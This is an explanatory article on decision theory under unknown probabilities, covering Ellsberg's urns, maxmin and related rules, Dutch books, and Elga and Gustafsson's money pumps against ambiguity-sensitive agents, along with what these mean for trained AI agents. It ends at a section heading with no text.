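# How learned agents can be exploited when they choose under unknown probabilities

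## Known risks, unknown probabilities and what it means to exploit an agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Under *risk*, the agent knows the probability of each outcome, as a gambler does at a fair roulette wheel. Under *ambiguity*, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, the agent knows those probabilities only partly or not at all, like a patient considering an operation that no surgeon has tried. People often treat the two situations differently, and theorists have argued since the 1960s about whether an agent can do so without exposing itself to loss.

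A *learned agent* is one whose choices come from training or from updating on data, rather than from fixed rules for each situation. Examples include neural networks that play gambling games and language models that forecast or trade. Such agents often have to choose without being told the odds. If they handle this badly, a counterparty may be able to profit by choosing which offers to make them. *Exploitability* is the amount such a counterparty can extract. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same agent.

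### Ellsberg's two urns

The classic test case comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Two urns each hold 100 balls, which are red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. Someone draws one ball from each urn, and a ticket for "red from A" pays $100 if the ball from urn A is red. Tickets for the other colour and urn work the same way. People are usually indifferent between the colours but prefer urn A, as Gilboa and Schmeidler describe in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986). They would rather hold "red from A" than "red from B", and "black from A" than "black from B".

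No single probability fits both preferences. Let p be the chooser's probability of red from urn B. Preferring red from A means that p is below 0.5, but preferring black from A means that 1 − p is below 0.5, so p is above 0.5. Risk aversion does not explain the preferences, because every ticket has the same two prizes, so its expected utility rises with the chance of winning whatever the chooser's utility for money. A hunch that urn B is mostly black does not explain them either, since it would make "black from B" the best ticket.

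An agent is *ambiguity-averse* if it prefers betting on an event of known probability to betting either for or against a comparable event of unknown probability. A minority of people have the opposite preference and are *ambiguity-seeking*. The term *ambiguity-sensitive* covers both. Ellsberg thought ambiguity aversion was deliberate and orderly, and described people who choose "as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than their best estimates imply. When he gave theorists such choices, Leonard Savage was among those who kept to the ambiguity-averse pattern, even though it violates his own axioms.

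A chooser may avoid urn B out of suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. In that case the offer itself carries information about the urn's contents, and an ordinary probability calculation recommends avoiding urn B. The forum post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* acknowledges this and adds that the puzzle starts only when the offer carries no such information.

People also differ in their attitudes to ambiguity. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 subjects who divided money among three assets. One asset paid out in a state with a known probability of one third. The other two paid out in states whose probabilities summed to two thirds but were otherwise unknown. On average the subjects were mildly ambiguity-averse. But a model with one uniform probability distribution fitted 44.8 percent of them better than a simple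 model of ambiguity aversion, while the ambiguity-aversion model fitted 42.9 percent better. Anyone who expects a machine trained on human text to inherit the human attitude to ambiguity would therefore need to specify which attitude they mean.

### Choosing with a set of priors

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the chooser has too little information about urn B to settle on one probability, and so keeps a *set of priors*, a collection of probability distributions that the chooser treats as possible without assigning them weights. Philosophers also call this a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each member holds one definite probability function.

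A committee still needs a way to decide. Under *maxmin expected utility*, the agent values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set and picks the option with the highest such value. For an option f, a utility function u and a set of priors C, the value is

V(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C },

where E_P stands for the expectation under the distribution P. Suppose C contains every chance of red from urn B between 0.3 and 0.7, and let utility equal dollars. "Red from A" is worth $50 under every prior. "Red from B" is worth between $30 and $70, so its value is $30. "Black from B" also comes out at $30, and Ellsberg's pattern follows.

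A maxmin agent's valuations don't add up as they would under a single probability, and this matters for exploitation. The agent values each of the two urn-B tickets at $30, but holding both guarantees $100 because the tickets hedge each other.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved which preferences amount to following this rule. The agent must rank all options consistently, its preferences must vary continuously, and it must never prefer an option that is worse in every state of the world. It must also satisfy two further axioms. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two options with the same *sure* prospect never reverses the preference between them. The standard theory requires this for mixtures with any third option, which rules out a preference for hedging. Uncertainty aversion requires that an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.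 For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back in urn B gives a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the maxmin agent values the mixture at $50 and each ticket alone at $30.

Other rules also make an agent sensitive to ambiguity. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, survey the main ones, and *Objective and Subjective Rationality* presents the rule with incomplete preferences alongside maxmin. Here is how each rule would treat the ticket "red from B", with illustrative settings.

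| Rule | How it works | Value of the $100 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Lowest expected utility over the priors | $30 |
| Choquet expected utility | Weights on events that need not sum to one (here 0.3 for each colour) | $30 |
| Alpha-maxmin | A weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utility (here three quarters on the lowest) | $40 |
| Smooth ambiguity | Probabilities over the priors themselves, with a curved function that penalises spread (here a square root, with 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely) | about $48 |
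| Incomplete preferences | One option ranks above another only if every prior agrees | none; neither better nor worse than "red from A" |

An agent that treated every composition of urn B as equally likely would value a bet on it at $50 and be indifferent between the urns. An ambiguity-averse agent therefore refuses to average over the compositions in this way, and it can refuse even if it fully understands probability theory.

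### Dutch books and money pumps

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own stated odds, that together lose money whatever the outcome. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to drawing red from urn B and also 0.6 to drawing black. It will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red, and $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is black. A bookmaker sells it both for $120. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses $20 whichever ball is drawn.

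Stated probabilities are *coherent* if they are consistent with at least one probability distribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, betting odds allow a Dutch book exactly when they are incoherent, provided that the bets are finite in number and of the ordinary kind. (For a long list of forecasts, a linear program can find the most profitable book.) The entry also notes that an incoherent agent loses nothing if it declines to bet, and that a bookmaker who got the direction of the trades wrong would hand it a sure profit. So incoherence makes an agent vulnerable, but it leads to a sure loss only if the agent trades with a competent counterparty.

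A *money pump* is a sequence of choices in which an agent gives up, for no gain, what it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The candidate holds A. A dean charges $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate then holds A again but has lost $60.

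Gustafsson agrees that this simple version exploits only short-sighted agents, since anyone who foresaw the whole scheme would refuse. He then gives a version that exploits an agent with foresight. The candidate, still holding A, hears the full plan in advance: first an offer to keep A for good for $20; if they decline, an offer to take B instead; and if they decline that too, an offer to take C. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last step they would choose C over A, so the middle step is really a choice between B and C, and they would choose B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and A minus $20, and the candidate prefers A by enough to pay the $20. If they had declined all three offers, they would have kept A without paying. Gustafsson's definition of a money pump requires that the agent know the full plan, because losing to somebody who simply knows more is no sign of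 irrationality.

### Four measures of doing badly

A sure loss leaves the agent worse off than when it started, whatever the state of the world. A Dutch book produces a sure loss, and verifying this doesn't require knowing the true probabilities.

A *dominated* plan does worse in every state than some other plan the agent could have followed, though it need not lose money. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes two bets on a proposition H, offered one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both yields $5 for certain, so refusing both is dominated. If an agent's probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8, the worst-case expected value is −$5 for Bet A and −$7.50 for Bet B. An agent that applies maxmin to each offer in isolation therefore refuses both and gains nothing.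 Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities. Chandler replied that a slightly weaker principle of sequential choice is compatible with at least one model of imprecise probabilities, and that Elga had given no reason for the stronger one.

*Regret* is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. If urn B holds 80 red balls, an agent that always bets on urn A wins $50 a round on average while the best policy wins $80, so the agent's regret is $30 a round. Nobody has cheated the agent, and its choices may have been sensible given what it knew. Unlike identifying a Dutch book, computing regret requires knowing the true state of the world.

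In game theory, exploitability has a narrower meaning. It is how much an opponent who plays the best response to the agent's fixed strategy wins, on average, beyond what the game would yield under perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play yields an average of zero. Against an agent that plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round.

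These measures give different results in practice, most clearly when an agent's beliefs are wrong. An agent certain that urn A is 90 percent red and 10 percent black is coherent, so no Dutch book exists against it and a test for sure losses would find no problem. But the agent will pay $85 for a ticket worth $50 on average, so a seller who knows the real mix makes an average of $35 per sale.

### Separate buying and selling prices

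The Dutch book theorem relies on an assumption that an ambiguity-averse agent can reject. Bruno de Finetti, one of the argument's originators, assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be glad to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probabilities, C.A.B. Smith questioned this in 1961 and Peter Walley later built a full theory without it. In Walley's theory, an agent has a highest price at which it will buy a bet and a lowest price at which it will sell it, and it does not trade at prices between the two.

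The maxmin agent with priors from 0.3 to 0.7 will pay at most $30 for the "red from B" ticket and sell it for no less than $70, and the same prices apply to black. The gap between these prices protects the agent. A counterparty who sells it both tickets collects at most $60 and owes $100, and one who buys both from it pays at least $140 to receive $100. If a rule forced the agent to sell as well as buy at $30, the counterparty could buy both tickets for $60 and make a certain profit of $40.

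Ambiguity aversion alone never exposes an agent to a one-shot Dutch book. Suppose that the agent never pays more for a gamble than the lowest expected value its priors assign to it. Under any one of those priors, each purchase has an expected gain of zero or more, so the whole bundle does too, and a bundle with a non-negative expected gain cannot lose in every state. The same argument covers selling, since selling a ticket is the same as buying the obligation to pay out on it at a negative price. The encyclopedia's appendix gives the full result, which is a one-sided counterpart of de Finetti's. An agent's buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of probabilities.

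If urn B actually holds 50 red balls, the agent forgoes $10 on average by turning down "red from B" at $40. This is regret, which a counterparty cannot collect as profit.

Problems arise when offers come one after another, but an agent can fix some of them by accounting for the bets it already holds. After buying "red from B" for $30, the maxmin agent should be willing to pay up to $70 for "black from B", because the two tickets together guarantee $100. The same applies to Elga's bets. An agent that looks one step ahead accepts Bet A because it would then accept Bet B and lock in $5. A maxmin agent forgoes the $5 only when it evaluates each offer in isolation.

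Information that arrives between offers is harder to deal with. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, after receiving new information, it carries out the plan it judged best beforehand. An ambiguity-averse agent can fail to do this, and Elga and Gustafsson prove under fairly weak assumptions that money pumps can exploit this failure in ambiguity-sensitive agents. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* claims that an agent can avoid being exploited if it remembers its earlier bets, including how they might have turned out, and adjusts its prices in response. Two agents with the same tickets and the same evidence could then choose differently because of their histories. Gustafsson's arguments rely on the principle that only what an agent can still reach should affect its choice, which rules out such differences. Much of the dispute over ambiguity is about whether rationality requires this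 principle.

### What training does and does not remove

Training may make an agent less exploitable, since an agent that loses money gets less reward, but its attitude to ambiguity depends on the data it learns from. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) starts from earlier findings on meta-training, in which an agent with memory practises on many different tasks and learns how to adapt to each. Such training tends to produce agents that act as if they held a single prior over the tasks. These agents are neutral about ambiguity, which gives some reason for optimism. But Grau-Moya and colleagues also produced ambiguity-sensitive agents by changing the experience that the agents learned from. A developer who never thought about ambiguity has therefore left the agent's attitude to it to whatever the data happened to contain.

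Training raises an agent's average reward over some distribution of situations. Two agents that behave identically in every situation with positive probability in training therefore receive the same average reward, even if one of them would give away everything it owns in a situation that never came up. A counterparty can look for such a situation. For instance, an agent trained only on single tickets at random prices has never been tested on two offers with a piece of news between them.

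A weakness may survive training even if it comes up there. If one training episode in 10,000 contains a sequence that costs the agent $100, fixing the weakness raises its average reward by only one cent per episode. But a counterparty who finds the sequence can offer it every time. Developers can include such counterparties in training so that the agent can learn from them, but experiments are needed to show how well this protects it against schemes that weren't included.

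Training for accuracy leaves a similar gap when it scores each answer on its own. Suppose urn B is in fact evenly mixed, and a forecaster gives red a probability of 0.55 when asked one question and black a probability of 0.55 when asked another. Under squared error, a common way of scoring forecasts, each answer's average penalty is only 0.0025 higher than the best possible forecast's. But a bookmaker who can make the forecaster bet at both probabilities sells it the two tickets for $110 and pays out $100.

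## A money pump against agents that avoid unknown probabilities

Two offers with a piece of news between them are enough to make an ambiguity-averse agent pay to keep something it already has. Elga and Gustafsson prove this for nearly every agent that treats known and unknown chances differently, whatever decision rule it follows. If they are right, ambiguity-averse behaviour does amount to "throwing away utility", which Ellsberg denied. An agent can avoid the loss in several ways, but most require it to take account of its earlier plans, offers it has declined or outcomes its evidence has ruled out.

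### A fair coin and an unknown chance

Let H be the proposition that a fair coin lands heads. Let U be a proposition whose chance lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, such as "the ball from urn B is red". The coin has no bearing on U. An H ticket pays $100 if H is true, and a U ticket pays $100 if U is true. As with the two urns, a maxmin agent values the H ticket at $50 and the U ticket at $30. (The numbers are only an illustration, and the proof needs none.)

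The agent now learns whether H and U have the same truth value, without learning what either truth value is. Let S be the proposition that they match. The agent updates prior by prior: it conditions each distribution in its set on the news in the ordinary way, then takes the lowest expected payout again. Consider the prior under which U has chance u. Because the coin is fair, the probability of S is 0.5u + 0.5(1 − u) = 0.5. It follows that

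P(H | S) = 0.5u / 0.5 = u

P(H | not S) = 0.5(1 − u) / 0.5 = 1 − u.

As u ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so do both results. The agent was sure that heads had a chance of exactly 0.5, but whichever news it gets, the chance could now be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Philosophers call this *dilation*. The chance of U is between 0.3 and 0.7 both before and after the news.

| Holding | Before the news | After "H and U match" | After "H and U differ" |
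|---|---|---|---|
| H ticket | $50 | $30 | $30 |
| H ticket less $1 | $49 | $29 | $29 |
| U ticket | $30 | $30 | $30 |

No single prior accounts for this fall in value. With u at 0.3, the H ticket is worth $30 after a match and $70 after a mismatch, which averages $50. With u at 0.7, the two values swap. The maxmin agent values the ticket at $30 after either result because it uses the 0.3 prior after a match and the 0.7 prior after a mismatch.

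A counterparty can charge for this. Suppose the agent holds the H ticket and owes $1, a package it values at $49. The counterparty explains two offers in advance. The agent can pay a fee now to keep the package and hear nothing. If it declines, it will hear whether H and U match, and may then exchange the package for a U ticket with no debt. The agent can see that it would make the exchange whichever news it heard, because it would then value the package at $29 and the U ticket at $30. Declining the fee therefore means ending up with the U ticket, which is worth only $30 to it today, so it will pay any fee below $19. If it pays $18, it is $18 worse off in every state of the world than if it had declined both the fee and the exchange.

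The largest possible fee grows with the agent's uncertainty about the chance of U. If that chance lies between 0.5 − d and 0.5 + d, the agent will pay up to just under 100d − 1 dollars. A range of 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the limit to $4, so an agent that gathers evidence about U becomes harder to exploit in this way.

An ambiguity-seeking agent has the same weakness. If it values tickets by their highest expected payout, the U ticket is worth $70 to it and the H ticket $50 before the news, but both are worth $70 afterward. If it held the U ticket less $1 after the news, it would therefore exchange it for the H ticket. Before the news, it will pay up to nearly $19 to prevent that exchange.

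### The reversal in general

Elga and Gustafsson state their assumptions as preferences between tickets, without mentioning probabilities, so that the proof also covers theories of ambiguity that nobody has invented yet. They require two preferences of an ambiguity-averse agent:

(1) it prefers the H ticket to the U ticket;

(2) it prefers a ticket that pays if H is false to a ticket that pays if U is false.

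The evidence about H only has to be less ambiguous than the evidence about U. For an ambiguity-seeking agent, the labels H and U swap. The agent must also have complete and transitive preferences before and after the news, meaning that it can always rank two tickets or call them equal and that its rankings never go in a circle.

The main assumption about learning, *Learning Elimination*, is that once the agent has learned something, its preference between two tickets depends only on what they pay in the states that are still possible. For example, suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 500. Someone who learns that the number is either 5 or 18 can compare two tickets by looking only at what each pays on those two numbers.

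Learning Elimination constrains what an agent prefers after it has learned something. It does not imply Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which constrains what the agent prefers before it learns anything. Under that principle, if two options pay the same whenever some event happens, the size of that shared payment can't affect which option the agent prefers. Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle, so an argument that assumed it would persuade nobody who finds those choices reasonable. Maxmin and Choquet expected utility both allow violations of the principle but are compatible with Learning Elimination.

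The proof is short. If H and U match, the H ticket and the U ticket pay in exactly the same states, so the agent is indifferent between them. The same goes for the tickets on not-H and not-U. If H and U differ, the H ticket pays exactly when the not-U ticket does, and the U ticket pays exactly when the not-H ticket does. The remaining question is how the agent ranks the H and U tickets after learning that H and U differ.

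- Suppose it likes the U ticket at least as much as the H ticket. Before the news it preferred the H ticket, by (1), and after either piece of news it no longer does.
- Suppose it prefers the H ticket. Then it also prefers the not-U ticket to the not-H ticket, because these pay the same as the H and U tickets respectively. But before the news it preferred the not-H ticket, by (2), and after either piece of news it no longer does.

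Either way, the agent knows in advance that one of its preferences will disappear or reverse no matter what it learns. The argument would fail if the agent treated S or not-S as negligible, but (1) and (2) together rule this out. No updating method that satisfies Learning Elimination avoids the result, so replacing prior-by-prior updating with another such method would not help.

### Updating that protects the plan

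An agent that gives up Learning Elimination can escape the money pump. In the coin example, the best plan is to decline the fee, hear the news, then exchange the package after a match and keep it after a mismatch. After a match the two tickets pay the same, so the exchange only cancels the $1 debt. Beforehand, the agent values this plan at $49.50, but after a mismatch it no longer wants to keep the package.

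The agent would want to keep the package after a mismatch if it dropped some of its priors. Keeping it is better under any prior with u below 0.495. If the agent retained only the priors from 0.3 to 0.49, it would value the package at $50 and the U ticket at $30, so it would follow its original plan. The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have developed update rules for maxmin agents that preserve the original plan in a similar way.

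Such a rule stops the pump, but the evidence gives no reason to drop those priors. Every prior gave a mismatch the same probability, 0.5, so learning that one occurred doesn't support any value of u over another. An agent that had started with the not-H ticket less $1 would have to drop the low values of u instead. Two agents with the same evidence would hold opposite opinions about U because they had bought different tickets.

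*The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* achieves the same result by correcting the value of the bets an agent holds, leaving its probabilities unchanged. Take an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue, where the chance of green is one third give or take one ninth. The agent accepts a bet that pays 9 units if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is green, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is blue. Whatever the urn contains, the chance of winning is one third, so the bet is worth exactly 3 units. If the coin lands heads, the agent is left with a bet on green, which has a worst-case value of 2 units, but the method still counts it as 3. The post calls this correction "the ghost of a departed bet". An agent that had bought the bet on green directly would not get the correction. Infra-Bayesian agents, which plan for the worst case, use an update that similarly tracks what the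 ruled-out outcomes would have paid.

This may be acceptable to someone building an agent. The agent needs a record of its earlier positions, but it keeps its package and pays no fee. Whether an ideally rational agent could reason this way is a separate question, which comes up again below under resolute choice.

### Beliefs that change when news is on the way

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. Hill holds that dynamic consistency should concern only the situations an agent expects to face, because those are the situations a plan covers. In Hill's example, an investor in a drug company knows that its product has a one-third chance of performing normally, but has no idea how the remaining two thirds divide between good and bad results. The usual argument against her Ellsberg-style preferences assumes that she expects to learn only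 whether the result is bad. If she thinks the company might also report nothing, she has another situation to plan for, and the argument no longer shows a conflict between her preferences now and later. Hill proves that whenever an agent envisages more than one contingency, some ambiguity-averse preferences are dynamically consistent with respect to those contingencies.

The agent in the money pump, however, knows that it will learn either S or not-S. According to Hill, a dynamically consistent maxmin agent with this knowledge must have a *rectangular* set of priors, one that contains every combination of a possible belief after S with a possible belief after not-S. In the coin example, if the chance of U can range from 0.3 to 0.7 after either piece of news, the set must include a prior that puts U at 0.3 after a match and at 0.7 after a mismatch. Under that prior, the chance of heads is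 0.3 in both cases, and so 0.3 overall. The H ticket is then worth $30 both before and after the news, and the reversal disappears. But the agent has to treat a coin it knows to be fair as possibly having a 30 percent chance of heads.

The agent must still decide whether to hear the news. Hill argues that the agent's priors may depend on that decision, and that it should evaluate each option using the priors it would have after choosing that option. Hill compares this to buying property insurance, where the buyer should use the probability of damage given the policy. The comparison is imperfect because insurance can make damage more likely by making the owner careless, whereas hearing the news doesn't affect the coin.

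Hill then proves when a dynamically consistent agent will never turn information down: its set of priors after agreeing to listen must lie inside its set after declining. In the coin example, only a set with a single prior meets this condition, because any spread in the chance of U would, by rectangularity, bring in priors under which the coin is biased, and these are not in the original set. So the agent avoids paying only if it settles on one probability for U as soon as it agrees to listen, which removes the ambiguity that the example was about.

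If the agent keeps the wider set, it refuses the news and pays the fee. Hill interprets a refusal as a sign that listening would make the agent miss other information it had expected. That could explain many refusals in practice, but the agent in Elga and Gustafsson's argument knows it will get no other information.

### From the reversal to a payment

An agent whose preferences reverse loses nothing until somebody makes it the right offers. To get from a reversal to a loss, Elga and Gustafsson assume that a small penalty can make any option slightly worse while leaving it preferred to the options it beat before. This assumption excludes agents that use ambiguity only to break ties. Such agents would never pay to avoid ambiguity, and Elga and Gustafsson do not count them as ambiguity-sensitive.

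Elga and Gustafsson also need an assumption about foresight. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and takes them as given when it chooses now. Philosophers have objected that this reasoning requires the agent to expect that it will choose rationally even after it has chosen irrationally. Elga and Gustafsson need a weaker assumption, because their argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after a mistake. Suppose that declining the fee were rational. The agent could then reach the later choices without making a mistake, so it would choose rationally there and exchange its package for the U ticket. But it prefers paying the fee to ending up with the U ticket, so declining is not rational after all.

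A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it later prefers something else. In the coin example, it declines to pay the fee, hears the news, keeps its package after a mismatch and does better than the sophisticated agent. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers several accounts of resoluteness and rejects them all. If the agent changes its preferences to stay with the plan, its original preferences needed changing, which is what the money pump was meant to show. If the agent can bind itself, it has an option that the original problem did not include, and a counterparty can make that option expensive. If the agent cares about sticking to plans, it cares about a sunk cost, because the reasons behind the plan no longer apply.

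A standard example seems to favour resoluteness. A mother has one treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin for it to giving it to either child outright. After the toss, she gives the treat to the winner and sees no reason to toss again, because it still matters to her that the other child could have won. Gustafsson replies that her preference is about fairness, and that a fairly awarded treat is a different outcome from an unfairly awarded one.

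Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend ambiguity aversion, but they too decline to base the defence on resoluteness. In the mother's case, each child has received a fair chance, and the mother would take that benefit back by changing her mind. They find no similar lasting benefit under ambiguity, where an agent that acted resolutely would be ignoring a change in what it knows.

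These objections concern what is rational, and a resolute machine can be built even if they are correct. If training selects a complete policy by its worst-case value as judged at the start, the policy includes what to do after a mismatch, and the agent does it. This protects the agent only in situations that the training covered.

### Paying for silence

Another response is to defend the agent's refusal of the news. Bradley and Stefánsson report that the economist Marciano Siniscalchi considers "information aversion" a misleading name, because the agent avoids information only when acquiring it would get in the way of a goal. In their own example, ten red and ten black balls are divided in unknown proportions between two urns of ten. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a ball from it. A bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails wins with a chance of exactly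 one half. Somebody who values knowing the chances will want to place that bet before learning the result of the toss, since afterwards only a bet at unknown odds remains. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that if it is reasonable to value known chances, it is also reasonable to avoid news that would take them away.

They also diagnose where the standard argument goes wrong. It relies on *Reduction*, the assumption that an agent values a plan exactly as it values a single gamble with the same payouts in every state. They say that an agent expecting news that will change the ambiguity before it chooses is in a different position from one that faces the single gamble, so it may value the plan and the gamble differently. It can then foresee that the H and U tickets will be equally ambiguous after the news, plan accordingly and carry out its plan.

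In the coin example such an agent may be consistent and still pay the fee. The two sides disagree about whether it gets anything for the money. Elga and Gustafsson think it doesn't, because turning down both offers would have left it with the same package for free. The package pays the same amount in each state whether or not the agent has heard the news. An agent that rejects Reduction could answer that the $18 was not a loss, because it bought a ticket with a known chance of winning, which is better than the same ticket after the odds have become unclear. But the benefit lies entirely in what the agent knows, and whoever controls the news can threaten it again with every new ticket. A developer who measures an agent by the money it ends up with would record $18 less each time.

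### Agents that don't look ahead

A sophisticated agent pays to avoid a trap that less foresighted agents fall into. A *myopic* agent treats each offer as if it were the last. A *naive* agent picks the best complete plan without considering whether it will follow that plan. Elga and Gustafsson give a variant of the pump that exploits both.

Suppose the agent begins with a U ticket, which it values at $30. The counterparty offers an H ticket in exchange for the U ticket and $19. The agent values the H ticket at $50, or $31 after the payment, so a myopic agent accepts. It then learns whether H and U match. Either way, it now values the H ticket at $30. The counterparty offers to trade back the U ticket plus $1, worth $31 in total, and the agent accepts again. It now has its original ticket and $18 less than it started with.

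A naive agent makes the same trades for a different reason. Its best plan is to buy the H ticket, trade back for the extra dollar if H and U match, and otherwise keep what it has. It follows this plan after a match, but after a mismatch it trades back anyway. In this version the counterparty collects $18 for certain and ends up with the same tickets as before.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had earlier argued against agents that avoid unknown probabilities. In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), they object that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. In one of their examples, as Elga and Gustafsson describe it, a naive agent follows a dominated plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought that a sophisticated agent would avoid this, and such an agent would indeed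 refuse to buy the H ticket in the variant above. The pump with the fee still exploits a sophisticated agent, because the agent pays the fee to avoid its own later choice.

Elga and Gustafsson compare their result with two others. In 1988 Teddy Seidenfeld showed that certain ambiguity-averse agents make a series of choices that leads to a result they initially ranked below one they could have guaranteed. He assumed that the agents rank lotteries with externally fixed probabilities in an orderly way, and that they reason backwards even from choices they could reach only by mistake. In 1993 Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton took Savage's axioms without the sure-thing principle, added dynamic consistency, and proved that the agent's beliefs must then amount to a single probability distribution. An ambiguity-averse agent that satisfies the remaining axioms must therefore be dynamically inconsistent.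 Elga and Gustafsson do without one of those axioms, which requires that the agent's view of which event is more likely never depend on the size of the prize. Defenders of ambiguity aversion could avoid the earlier conclusions by rejecting one of these assumptions, but now they have fewer to reject.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

The proof still assumes, among other things, that preferences are complete. An agent that follows the incomplete-preference rule can't rank the two tickets in the coin example because its priors disagree. The H ticket does better for u below 0.5, and the U ticket does better for u above 0.5. The agent also doesn't count the tickets as equal. Gustafsson calls this a *preferential gap*. A small change in price, such as adding a $10 debt to the H ticket, still leaves the agent with no preference between the two. Such an agent lacks preferences (1) and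 (2), so the proof does not apply to it.

*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a separate pump for these agents. In a simple attempt, the agent holds the H ticket and may exchange it for the U ticket, then may exchange the U ticket for the H ticket less $1. Neither trade goes against its preferences, and making both loses it $1. But the agent need not accept both, and if it stops after the first, the counterparty has only swapped one ticket for another.

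Gustafsson therefore builds a version that leaves a cautious agent no choice. The agent holds the H ticket and faces up to four decisions:

1. It can pay $1 and leave with the H ticket, or continue.
2. It can leave with the H ticket less $2, or continue.
3. It can leave with the U ticket, or continue.
4. It can keep the H ticket for free, or take the U ticket less $1.

At the fourth decision the agent has no preference, so it might take the U ticket less $1. At the third, continuing could leave it with that outcome, which is worse than the U ticket, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the U ticket, so it stops and takes the U ticket. At the second, it might choose either the H ticket less $2 or the U ticket. At the first, continuing could leave it with the H ticket less $2, which is worse than the H ticket less $1, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the H ticket less $1. So it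 pays the dollar, although it could have reached the fourth decision and kept the ticket for free.

An agent can avoid this money pump by never choosing an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. It would not take the U ticket less $1 at the fourth decision, because it had declined the U ticket at the third. It would not accept the H ticket less $2 after declining the H ticket less $1. Because it can foresee these refusals, it has no need for caution and keeps its dollar. The rule never forces an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences to act against a preference, because such an agent moves on to a later decision only if at least one result available there is no worse than what it gave up, and the rule still allows that result.

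The rule matters for the well-known *coherence arguments* about AI. Their premises are that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated plan, and that highly capable agents will not do this. Their conclusion is that highly capable agents will maximise expected utility. But the classic theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage establish only which preferences an expected-utility function can represent, and are not about dominated plans. Money-pump arguments are about dominated plans, but they also assume, among other things, that the agent doesn't follow a rule like the one above. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and for the independence axiom presuppose complete preferences, so they would also be undermined if the argument for completeness fails.

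Gustafsson replies to rules of this type, which he discusses as a requirement to follow one's plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He argues that the only reason to reject the U ticket less $1 was that the full U ticket was available, and at the fourth decision it no longer is. What the agent turned down earlier is a sunk cost, and it has no preference between the two remaining options, so choosing either is not irrational.

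That may be correct about rationality, but the counterparty still can't take money from an agent that follows the rule, whether or not rationality requires it. This matters because coherence arguments are predictions about what capable agents will do. To follow the rule, an agent must remember what it has declined and recognise a worse version when offered one, so a system that handles each offer in a fresh session can't follow it.

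### What the counterparty needs

The counterparty needs no inside information about H or U, so the pump meets Gustafsson's condition that the exploiter must not simply know more than the agent. But the counterparty must know the agent's preferences, including its preferences after the news. The general proof shows that one of two pairs of tickets produces a reversal, but not which one, so a counterparty that guessed wrong might collect nothing.

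The counterparty also has to control the flow of information. In the pump with the fee, the agent can't block the news for free, and it is certain that the later exchange will be offered. If it could ignore the news, sell its ticket elsewhere or give the ticket to someone with instructions to keep it, it would have no reason to pay $18. If it suspected a bluff, it might decline to pay. The counterparty would then have to give up a U ticket and cancel a $1 debt in return for an H ticket, which is a poor trade if U is as likely as heads. The variant for naive and myopic agents is better for the counterparty because it needs no threat and guarantees a profit.

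Elga and Gustafsson conclude that if vulnerability to money pumps is a mark of irrationality, then ambiguity sensitivity is irrational. They acknowledge that this also requires a proof that suitable preferences without ambiguity sensitivity are safe, since a flaw shared by every possible agent would not count against any of them. This safety is easy to check in the coin example. An agent with a single probability of 0.5 for U values both tickets at $50 before and after the news. It declines the fee, hears the news, and exchanges its package for the U ticket because doing so removes the $1 debt.

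Experiments suggest that people do not let themselves be money-pumped repeatedly. Gustafsson doesn't regard this as a problem, because he is concerned with whether the preferences are rational, not whether the scheme makes money. In his view, people who change their preferences to escape a money pump have learned that their old preferences were irrational.

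## Agents trained on urns to avoid or seek the unknown

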